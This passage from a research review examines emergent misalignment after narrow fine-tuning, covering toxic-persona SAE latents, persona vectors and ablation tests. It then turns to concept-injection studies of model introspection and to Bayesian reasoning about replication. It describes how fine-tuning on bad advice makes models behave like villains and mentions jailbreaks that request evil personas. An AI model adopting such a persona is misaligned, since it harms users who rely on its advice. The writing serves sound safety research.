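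Wang's team also found evidence for why narrow training would strengthen this latent. Adding its direction to the original model lowered the training loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. Training on bad advice can therefore reduce the loss by making the model more like a villain in general, which also leads it to behave like a villain in other ways.

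Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, used open Qwen models and didn't need an SAE. They sorted a fine-tuned model's answers into misaligned and aligned ones and took the difference of means, as in AxBench, to get a direction w. To ablate such a direction, researchers subtract from each activation x its component along w:

x′ = x − (x·w / ‖w‖²) w

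As Wang and colleagues describe the results, adding the direction w made an aligned model misaligned. Soligo's team then ablated the direction from many different misaligned models, which became more aligned, so a direction from one fine-tuned model worked in others. Models fine-tuned from the same original can also share an activation space closely enough to compare their directions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Soligo's team found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between directions from different datasets.

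In the Anthropic paper *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) started from a description of a trait instead of a misaligned model. For the trait "evil", they gave open Qwen and Llama models system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) telling them to be evil or kind. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations in the two cases. Adding the vector strengthens the trait and subtracting the vector suppresses it, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Chen's team also measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model along the vector. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that this shift correlated strongly with how much the model expressed the trait.

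| | Wang and colleagues | Soligo and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | Open Qwen models | Open Qwen and Llama models |
| Source of the direction | SAE latent | Misaligned and aligned answers | Evil and kind system prompts |
| Needs a misaligned model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test of adding it | Causes misalignment | Causes misalignment | Strengthens the trait |
| Test of removing it | Subtraction | Ablation, including in other fine-tuned models | Subtraction |

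Ablating a direction is a stricter test than subtracting it, because ablation only removes what is there. Subtraction can push a model past zero along the direction, as with the "Texas" latents, and so improve its behavior even if the direction did not cause the problem.

### Comparing directions across models

Cosine similarity can't show whether the three teams found the same direction, because GPT-4o and the open models have separate activation spaces. Researchers can match latents from different sparse autoencoders by checking whether they fire on the same inputs, but people outside OpenAI can't read GPT-4o's activations. They can still compare how the directions affect behaviour, whether each one works across datasets, and which texts activate it.

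All three directions can produce bad behaviour. This is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because many other directions can too. Wang's team selected ten latents for this effect, and these don't all cause the same kind of misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions without making it less accurate, while a latent for sarcasm and satire causes factual errors.

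The transfer evidence is more informative because both Wang's latent and Soligo's direction affected models trained on several datasets, so neither can represent only one topic. Wang's team tested both code and advice, but the high similarities between Soligo's directions may depend on the datasets' similar format.

Wang's toxic persona latent and Chen's vector seem to represent something similar. In ordinary text, the latent is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestrained character. Its peak activity distinguishes these jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. Chen's vector also comes from telling a model to play a character, in this case an evil one. The teams could test the similarity more directly by running the same texts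 through their models and checking whether the texts rank in the same order by activation along each team's direction.

The different methods make a shared artefact less likely, but the groups weren't fully separate. Owain Evans co-wrote both Betley's paper and *Persona Vectors*. Wang's team thanks him and Jack Lindsey, another co-author of *Persona Vectors*, for feedback. Two of Soligo's co-authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the SAE probing studies.

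### Replications in open models

Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen, who also co-wrote *Persona Vectors*, worked on a similar project in May 2025. They stopped when they learned of OpenAI's work, but published their results as a partial replication, *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, took the difference between each model's mean activations before and after fine-tuning, and looked for SAE latents with similar directions.

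In Llama, Arditi and Chen found latents for psychological manipulation and for jailbreaks that ask for an evil persona. In Qwen, they found latents for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains such as Sauron. Ablating ten chosen latents in each model significantly reduced misalignment but didn't eliminate it. Their study differed from OpenAI's in many details. For example, they trained their SAEs on the chat models and included a little misaligned text.

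Their study also lets us compare SAE latents with a difference of means within one model. The ten Llama latents had cosine similarities of only 0.079 to 0.134 with the overall change. If the latents' directions were at right angles to one another, the ten Llama latents would together account for about 11% of the change's squared length, and the ten Qwen latents for about 9%, so most of the change must lie in other directions. Some of it may have nothing to do with misalignment, since fine-tuning on good medical advice also strengthened the ten Llama latents, though by less.

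Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the SAE analysis on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same area, so that changes due to the topic would mostly cancel. A single latent in Gemma 3 27B, which activates on requests for an uncensored or evil assistant, produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning.

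Vetter's team also steered with 50 randomly chosen latents per model, taken from the 200 that had increased most. At their best settings, these latents produced an average of 0.06% misaligned answers in Gemma 2 and Llama, and 0.20% in Qwen. The latents the team had selected by description averaged between 2.2% and 4.6%. So the descriptions helped find effective latents, although only a fifth of those selected caused misalignment.

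The removal tests gave less consistent results. Subtracting one Gemma 2 latent reduced misalignment to nearly 1% in all three areas of advice. But subtracting the latents that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen didn't reliably reverse it across areas. A direction that can make a model misaligned may not be the one through which fine-tuning misaligned it.

Three of the four effective Llama latents had already appeared in Arditi and Chen's study. But Vetter's team used the same Llama SAE, so the overlap is only weak evidence that a new SAE would find them. The Gemma results are more independent because they come from Google's SAEs.

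### One direction or several

Li and colleagues pose the most serious challenge to the idea of a single direction. They noticed that the datasets behind Soligo's result all contain requests for advice, and extracted directions from models trained on other kinds of data. One dataset contained harmless but unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the conversations as code without changing the content.

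| Model | Datasets compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

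The transfer test also failed. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave 4.48% misaligned answers. Ablating its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, where one latent worked for both code and advice. A difference of means picks up whatever separates the two sets of answers, including style and subject, which may differ between code and advice. Wang's team ranked latents by their average increase across nine fine-tuned models, which favours latents that all the datasets strengthen. Olmo may also differ from GPT-4o. Repeating the SAE analysis on Li's Olmo models would help decide between these explanations.

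Li's team also argues against the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned model behaved worse on prompts that resembled its training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between a prompt's distance from that data and the severity of bad behaviour. Models with an evil system prompt showed almost no correlation on average, but it was −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma. The result counts against a persona that is equally strong everywhere, but fine-tuning could still strengthen a persona that some prompts activate more than others.

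Nadaf proposes that the persona occupies a small subspace. He told Qwen2.5-14B that the speaker was either reckless or cautious, then had it read the same answers in both conditions, much as Chen's team used contrasting prompts. He extracted a four-dimensional subspace for each of four areas, including code, from the differences between the two conditions. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical and random subspaces score about 0.0008.

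Removing the shared subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the removal may have blocked the effect of fine-tuning as a whole, rather than only its generalisation to other behaviour.

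A subspace could explain part of Li's result, because two directions at right angles can lie in the same subspace. Checking whether the insecure-code direction lies in a subspace like Nadaf's would test this. Even if it does, the rise to 15.28% would remain unexplained. Nadaf's fine-tuned models also did not reproduce Betley's control. They gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose.

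In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components instead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, then ranked attention heads by how far each moved the original model towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing each model's top five heads with the original versions lowered misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medical advice, from 50.7% to 12.5% for financial, and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. These rates come from only nine prompts. All three datasets are also in the advice format that Li's team found to give similar directions, so the shared heads may not appear after training on insecure code.

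Some of the disagreement may come from the behaviour itself. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the effect largely disappeared when the researchers controlled for answer length. OpenAI had reported that 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign GPT-4o, and that result would be worth repeating with the same control. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models and found that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently. So two directions that lower the overall rate equally could be suppressing different behaviours, and a transfer test would reveal this only if it scored each behaviour separately.

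## Concept injection: the effect recurs and its explanation is disputed

In a concept injection experiment, researchers add the steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* announced the first results on 29 October 2025. Several teams have since found that open models sometimes report injections too. The teams disagree about how the models do it, and one attempt to repeat the experiment found no effect.

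### Lindsey's protocol

The full account is by Jack Lindsey, who also worked on attribution graphs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models. He first made a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words. For "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread.", recorded the residual stream at one layer just before the answer, and subtracted the average for other words:

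v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

In a new conversation, he then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. After the model's reply of "Ok", he asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey added the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, at the layer it came from, starting at the line break before this question and continuing until the end of the answer.

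Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim to detect an injected concept, name the right one, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because steering makes a model more likely to write about the concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words. For example, after "amphitheaters" was injected in a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote the word in the middle of a sentence, and then changed its answer.

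Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The models often failed to report weaker injections, and stronger ones produced garbled text or answers about the concept itself. None of the production models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection, so a false positive rate above about 3% is unlikely.

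### Replications in open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, followed this protocol most closely. They tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with Lindsey's 50 words and 771 others. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used 500 concepts and worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B.

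Two other teams measured the effect differently. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected the concept only while the model processed the first part of the conversation, then removed it before asking the question, so any effect had to come from what the model had stored about the earlier tokens. They gave the model the opening "The answer is" and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word, rather than letting it write an answer. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into single sentences in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the model's scores for "YES" and "NO".

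An independent researcher also ran Lindsey's test on Llama 3.1 405B, and had no successes.

| Study | Model | Concepts | Detection | Correct naming | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 50 | About 20%, including correct naming | Same 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 821 | 30–60% in early layers | Comparatively rare | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 821 | At least 25% at the best layer | Some of the time | 0% |
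| Independent researcher | Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 0 in 400, including correct naming | Same 0 | 0 in 80 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 500 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 9 | 0.3% or 39.9%, depending on the prompt | Well above chance for several concepts | 0.2% or 0.8% |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | None beyond a general shift towards "yes" | Not tested | Baseline subtracted |

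The detection figures measure different things. Lindsey's 20% counts only answers that name the right concept, while Lederman and Mahowald's rates include answers that name a wrong one. Their rates also exclude incoherent answers. If half of a model's answers were coherent and 30% of those claimed a detection, the reported rate would be 30%, but only 15% of all trials would include a claim.

The two figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B come from different prompts. With wording close to Lindsey's, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document that explains how a transformer can carry information forward from earlier activations and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. If the document had only made the model more likely to say "yes" regardless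 of injection, both probabilities should have risen by similar amounts.

Other prompts worked even better, for reasons nobody has explained. In one version, the team asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and replaced the document with meaningless filler text. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on trials with an injection and on trials without one, was then 84%, compared with about 70% with the explanatory document and the original wording. But a model might be able to answer the vaguer question from the concept's ordinary effect on its activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document had the opposite effect and lowered balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

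### Two results for Llama 3.1 405B

The independent researcher concluded that the ability probably comes from Anthropic's post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lederman and Mahowald report detections in the same Llama model, so the two results seem to conflict.

| | Lederman and Mahowald | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 821 nouns | "Love" and "all caps" |
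| Layers | Eight, from 20% to 90% of the way through | Mainly two-thirds of the way through; also 56%, 71% and 79% |
| Strengths | 3 to 11, with main results from 7 to 10 | 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18, with finer steps in between |
| What counts | Claiming a detection | Claiming it first, naming the right concept and staying coherent |
| Answers included | Coherent ones | All |
| Grader | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

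The criteria explain part of the difference. A coherent answer that claims a detection and wrongly guesses "apple" counts as a detection in the first study and a failure in the second. The first study also graded naming more loosely, because its grader was told to be very lenient and accept related ideas, such as "cold" for "snow". Lederman and Mahowald themselves found this grader too permissive at times and preferred to search for the exact word.

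The choice of injection layer probably matters too. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama named the concept correctly most often when it was injected at layer 30, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 100. Coherence dropped sharply at layers 50 to 60. The independent researcher had copied Lindsey's choice of layer, which works for Claude, and so tested only the later part of the network. Weak injections there left the text coherent but the concept didn't appear, while strong ones made the model name the concept in nonsensical text. Lederman and Mahowald's coherence results suggest that this could happen at later layers even if the model can report injections at earlier ones.

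The injection strengths are harder to compare, because the same value can change the activations by different amounts if the teams scaled their vectors differently. The independent researcher also ran the model with weights rounded to 8 bits, which could have disrupted its activations.

The null result is also weaker evidence than 400 trials would suggest, because the trials were split among two concepts, five strengths and two prompts. Only 40 used Lindsey's prompt at the best strength. If the true success rate there were 20%, 40 failures in a row would be almost impossible, but at 5% they would happen about 13% of the time. Neither concept is among the 821 in the other study, so they could also be hard for Llama.

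Together, the two results fit a model that sometimes reports an early injection but seldom names the injected concept, and that can't both report a late injection and name its concept. The null result is good evidence that Lindsey's best setting for Claude doesn't carry over to Llama. It doesn't show that only Anthropic's training produces the effect, and Gemma's 4.6% is evidence against that. A direct test would be to run the 50 original words at layers 30 and 40 and score the answers by both sets of criteria.

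### A general shift towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the check with 20 questions. The models still answered "no" to most of the questions they normally answered that way, with two main exceptions. In the injected trials, Qwen said 22.7% of the time that it had a special interest in fruits, and Llama said 11.2% of the time that snakes have eyelids.

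A harder version of this control kept the wording of the experiment but asked about something absurd, whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always answered "no" without an injection, but answered "yes" in up to 12–16% of trials with one. The set-up therefore produces some false agreement, though "yes" answers were less common than the 30–60% for the real question.

These controls count answers, and a study of 14 open models argues that answers can hide a shift. A model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. If d is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and the model must choose between them, then

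P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose an injection adds 3 to d. For a question such as "Is the Earth flat?", d might rise from −10 to −7, which leaves the probability of "yes" below 0.1%, so the injection would seem to have no effect. For a question the model is less sure about, d might rise from −2 to 1, which raises the probability from 12% to 73% and would look like a detection.

Hahami and colleagues found such a push in Llama 3.1 8B. The model seemed to detect injections at the first layer with up to 97.3% accuracy after the team corrected for its usual preference for "NO". But the strongest injections raised d by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for factual questions, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength. The yes-or-no question therefore gives no evidence of detection in this model.

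The 14-model study is less conclusive. On average, the detection question shifted by only 0.013 more than the factual ones, and zero is well within the margin of error. But this average combines very different results, from +4.14 for Qwen-1.7B to −2.83 for Qwen-32B. The study also found that injections tend to pull d towards zero, whichever answer the model normally favours. They even lowered the model's confidence in "yes" when that was the correct answer to a factual question, which a simple bias towards "yes" wouldn't do.

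If the pull is stronger for more confident answers, factual questions are an unfair comparison. A model is usually more certain that the Earth isn't flat than that nobody has injected a thought, so subtracting the factual shift could hide a real detection. A better control would use questions on which the model starts out as unsure as it is about injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran a similar control. Answers to opinion questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by at most 8 percentage points, while answers to the detection question shifted by up to 39.1. Answers to questions the model often gets wrong shifted by up to 25.8 points, and with several prompts they shifted more than answers to the detection question. The control therefore weakens the uncertainty explanation for the best prompts but not for all of them.

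Other tasks avoid the problem because "yes" isn't one of the answers. Hahami's team showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which it was. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time. It could do both only when the concept was injected in the early layers. A general shift toward "yes" can't explain these results, but the model might be picking the sentence whose words it has processed strangely, much as it might pick out a sentence with a misprint.

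### Inference from an odd-looking prompt

Steering a model towards a concept makes it predict more text about that concept. A model steered towards "bread" may assign unusually low probability to a conversation that never mentions bread, and it could infer from this that something has changed. It would then be reasoning about the text, with no access to its own activations.

Lederman and Mahowald tested this by showing the steered model a transcript of the same conversation with a fictional second model and asking whether the researcher had injected a thought into the second model. The transcript contains no evidence either way, but the steered models often answered "yes". When Qwen was steered in its later layers, it did so about as often as when asked about itself, and even more often at the highest steering strengths. When it was steered in its early layers, it reported an injection up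 to 51 percentage points more often when asked about itself. The largest gap in Llama was 15 points.

The researchers also considered whether a model might be more likely to attribute strange states to itself than to others. They replaced the "Ok" in the conversation with an out-of-place word such as "Blood". Without an injection, models sometimes claimed that the fictional model had received a thought, but never claimed to have received one themselves. An odd prompt alone was therefore not enough to make a model report falsely about itself.

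Lederman and Mahowald first concluded that the gap in the early layers showed direct access to internal states. They later found that the comparison was flawed because the prompt about the other model contained the whole transcript and was therefore much longer. When they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, early-layer claims became about as rare as in the transcript test. With a short prompt about another model, claims were much more common than with the transcript prompt, though still often less common than in the original test.

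This remaining gap supports direct access, but it depends on an unfamiliar chat format, and the two researchers wrote that they had lost confidence in their earlier reading. They also changed the paper's title from one about separating direct access from inference to *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic*. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence for direct access is relying on a claim the researchers no longer make with confidence.

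### Detecting something without knowing what

The new title refers to the finding that models can report that a concept was injected without being able to identify it. Qwen3-235B named a specific wrong concept in 4,733 cases, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, but they should have resembled the injected concept if the models had partial access to the content.

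Qwen's default word choice partly explains this, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word". Llama gives "apple" only 0.01%, so its preference for the word after an injection remains unexplained. Lindsey had found something similar in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. When that model reported detecting a concept though none had been injected, its most common guesses were "apple" and "elephant".

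The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. In Qwen, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and after about 43 words for those at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the middle and later layers. This suggests that the model produced many correct names because the steering vector pushed it towards the word while it wrote.

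The 14-model study found a similar lack of specificity. The researcher asked each model whether the injected thought was about a particular concept, and injected either that concept or an unrelated one. The matching concept did not increase "yes" responses significantly more than the unrelated one in any model.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side, because they removed the injection before asking the question. They gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one the researcher had injected. A push towards the word "death" can't explain a preference for the number beside it in the list. With the best prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B put nearly all of the probability on the right number for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but it never identified "cats" or "bread". The team read these probabilities from a layer near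 the output, not from written answers.

This shows that the activations still carry the concept after the injection ends. Lederman and Mahowald objected that the model may not use that information when it reports a detection, and Pearson-Vogel's team accepted the objection. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that improved detection generally also improved identification (a correlation of 0.68 across 24 prompts). But detection was at chance level with the prompt that gave the best identification, and the two larger models showed no significant correlation.

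### The path from injection to answer

Macar and colleagues looked inside Gemma 3 27B for the computation that produces the report. They tested their simplest hypothesis, that some concept vectors happen to point along a direction that promotes "yes". They divided the concepts into 242 that the model often detected and 258 that it rarely did, and found the direction that separated the two groups. Giving often-detected concepts the value of rarely detected ones along this direction lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping their original value and replacing the rest of the vector instead lowered it to 44.4%, so both the direction and the rest of the vector contribute.

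The team then took pairs of often-detected concepts, A and B, and injected the difference between their vectors both as A − B and as B − A. For 23.3% of the pairs, both injections led to detections. A single direction can't explain this, because if A − B pushes the model towards "yes" along that direction, then B − A must push it away.

They propose a two-stage circuit. Features soon after the injected layer respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no". Different concepts activate different early features, but these converge on a common set of later ones. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. This evidence, from a different model and method, supports Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detecting a concept and identifying it.

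Two other teams used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, and found signs of a suppressed answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same rise and fall in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, even on trials where the models denied detecting anything. When the two researchers asked unrelated questions, injections made "yes" less likely in the middle layers, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the rise.

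Post-training seems to create both the ability to detect injections and some of the suppression of that ability. Gemma without post-training reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, and about as often in trials with one. Macar and colleagues also tested Olmo, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. Training on good answers alone wasn't enough for Olmo to distinguish the two cases. It began to do so after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When the team removed the direction behind refusals from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and detection with correct naming rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives also rose, from zero to 7.3%. The original 10.8% may therefore underestimate how often the model registers an injection.

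A model can have a circuit that responds to disturbances without being able to introspect. Lindsey's definition requires the model to represent that it is in a certain state before it reports this, and he says his experiments provide only indirect evidence. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that models can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to the input text. If so, the models may detect that something is unusual without registering that it happened inside them. Pearson-Vogel's team claims only that models can report interventions, and didn't test whether they can make this distinction.

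### Ties between the teams

Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, both among the researchers behind attribution graphs, advised the Gemma study, and its two first authors were in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The study's agreement with Lindsey's results is therefore less independent than the change of model suggests. Lederman and Mahowald, of the University of Texas at Austin, thank Lindsey for discussions and built on public code by Neev Parikh. Pearson-Vogel's team is at Charles University, and Hahami's is at Harvard and the University of Chicago.

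All of these teams reused some of Lindsey's materials. Lederman and Mahowald used his words and prompt, Pearson-Vogel's team adapted his prompt, and Hahami's team took its simple concepts from his appendix. A quirk of the prompt could therefore have affected several studies. Macar and colleagues tried seven versions of the prompt on Gemma and Qwen3-235B. The models still detected injected concepts when the prompt invited them to discuss any concept they liked if they detected nothing, and when it penalised any mention of a concept. This makes it unlikely that the models claimed detections just to have a reason to write about the concept. Lindsey tested the first of these two variants on Opus 4.1 and found a detection rate of 18% in 50 trials, close to the original rate.

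Nobody has published results from the newer controls, the transcript test and the mismatched-concept test, on Claude models, where the best-known result was found. Only people with access to Claude's activations can run these tests.

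## How much agreement between teams adds as evidence

The teams that studied concept injection worked at different institutions and mostly on different models, but all of them reused some of Lindsey's materials. If those materials caused the effect, several papers would be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much the additional papers add, but it requires guessing a few probabilities.

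### Bayes' rule with a shared artefact

The odds of a finding are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule updates them when reports come in:

odds after = odds before × P(reports if true) / P(reports if false)

Suppose a team always reports a finding if it is true, and reports it with probability 0.1 if it is false. One report then multiplies the odds that the finding is true by 1/0.1, or 10. If two teams err independently, they both report a false finding with probability 0.01, so their two reports multiply the odds by 100. This would raise odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) to 25 to 1 (about 96%).

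Now suppose the teams use the same training loss, and that if the finding is false, there is a 0.1 probability that the loss produces it for every team. Two reports of a false finding can then come from the artefact, with probability 0.1, or from two chance errors without it, with probability 0.9 × 0.01. The total is 0.109. For n teams, with e for the probability of a chance error and s for that of a shared artefact, the odds are multiplied by

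1 / (s + (1 − s)eⁿ)

| Teams that agree | Factor if independent | Probability | Factor with a possible shared artefact | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 71% | 5.3 | 57% |
| 2 | 100 | 96% | 9.2 | 70% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.6% | 9.9 | 71% |
| Any number | No limit | Up to 100% | Below 10 | Below 71.5% |

As n grows, eⁿ shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1/s, which is 10 in this example. A hundred teams that could all have the artefact therefore provide slightly less evidence than one team whose method rules it out. If the third team instead used a different method that the artefact can't affect, the factor for three reports would rise from 9.9 to 92 and the probability from 71% to about 96%.

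Several of these assumptions are artificial. Nobody has measured e or s for interpretability research, and the ceiling depends entirely on s, from 100 if s is 0.01 to about 3 if s is 0.3. In practice, an artefact may affect only some teams, and many findings are only partly true, such as the claim that a latent represents Arabic script.

Teams also miss true findings. If each team reports a true finding only 80% of the time, two reports multiply the odds that the finding is true by 5.9, but three multiply them by only 5.1. The third report lowers the odds because this artefact leads every team to report the finding, whereas teams would sometimes miss a true one.

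### Wimsatt and illusory robustness

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several different methods lead to it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explains the appeal of robustness with a similar calculation. A chain of reasoning fails if any step fails, but if a conclusion has m independent lines of support and each fails with probability p, the probability that they all fail is pᵐ.

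Wimsatt describes four steps for analysing robustness. Researchers compare independent methods, look for results that stay the same, find the conditions on which the agreement depends, and explain any cases where it fails. He warns that robustness is illusory when the methods only seem independent.

Wimsatt's main example is group selection, in which evolution favours some groups of organisms over others. The biologist Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models, and almost all predicted that group selection would rarely matter. But in Wade's experiments with flour beetles, it was strong enough to overcome selection between individuals. Wade found five unrealistic assumptions common in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Some of the modellers had been sympathetic to group selection, so a shared opinion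 couldn't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of treating groups as mere collections of individuals.

The Othello studies show how the four steps can work. Huben and Arditi's group both found very few board features, partly because both looked at layer 6. Huben's later runs on other layers correspond to Wimsatt's third step, and Singh and colleagues' account of what the later layers compute corresponds to the fourth. But the two groups also shared a game and a model design, and they could not have worked out from Wimsatt's account that they should vary the layer first. He acknowledges that even the best investigators can miss failures of independence for a long time.

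### One instrument or two

It may seem obvious that two independent instruments are better than one used twice. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, show that this isn't always true. In their model, an instrument is fully reliable with probability r. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a regardless of the truth. Two positive reports from separate instruments support the hypothesis more than two from the same instrument only if

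1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0

Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 50% at first, and the instruments test a consequence that holds with probability 0.75 if the hypothesis is true and 0.25 if it is false. Their model then gives these probabilities for the hypothesis:

| Values of r and a | One positive report | Two from the same instrument | One from each of two instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.5 | 62.5% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
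| Both 0.2 | 59.6% | 68.9% | 66.8% |

In the second row, a randomiser would rarely give two consecutive positive reports. A second positive report is therefore good evidence that the instrument works, which also makes the first report more credible.

We can apply the model to the early 2025 studies in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines, with Gemma Scope as the instrument and "the SAEs lose" as the positive report. If these SAEs were defective, they would lose almost every time, so a would be close to 1 and the inequality would hold for any r. By this reasoning, Kantamneni and colleagues' repeat with Llama Scope added more evidence than another test of Gemma Scope would have.

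That conclusion seems right, but a randomiser is a poor model of a defective SAE because it gives a fresh random answer each time, while an SAE has the same defects in every study. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises the model for this reason and shows that varied sources regain their advantage if unreliable ones are systematically biased. A flawed SAE can also provide some relevant information, but according to *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), both models assume that an unreliable instrument provides none.

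Bovens and Hartmann also found that when one instrument tests two different consequences of a hypothesis, a second positive report can make the hypothesis less likely. This can happen when the tests are weak and the instrument is probably unreliable and would often give positive reports whether or not the consequences were true. Automated labelling of latents carries a similar risk. If a labeller finds a good description for every latent, including those from a network with random weights, another good description is mostly evidence that the labeller would find one for anything it was given.

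### Diversity as ruling out rivals

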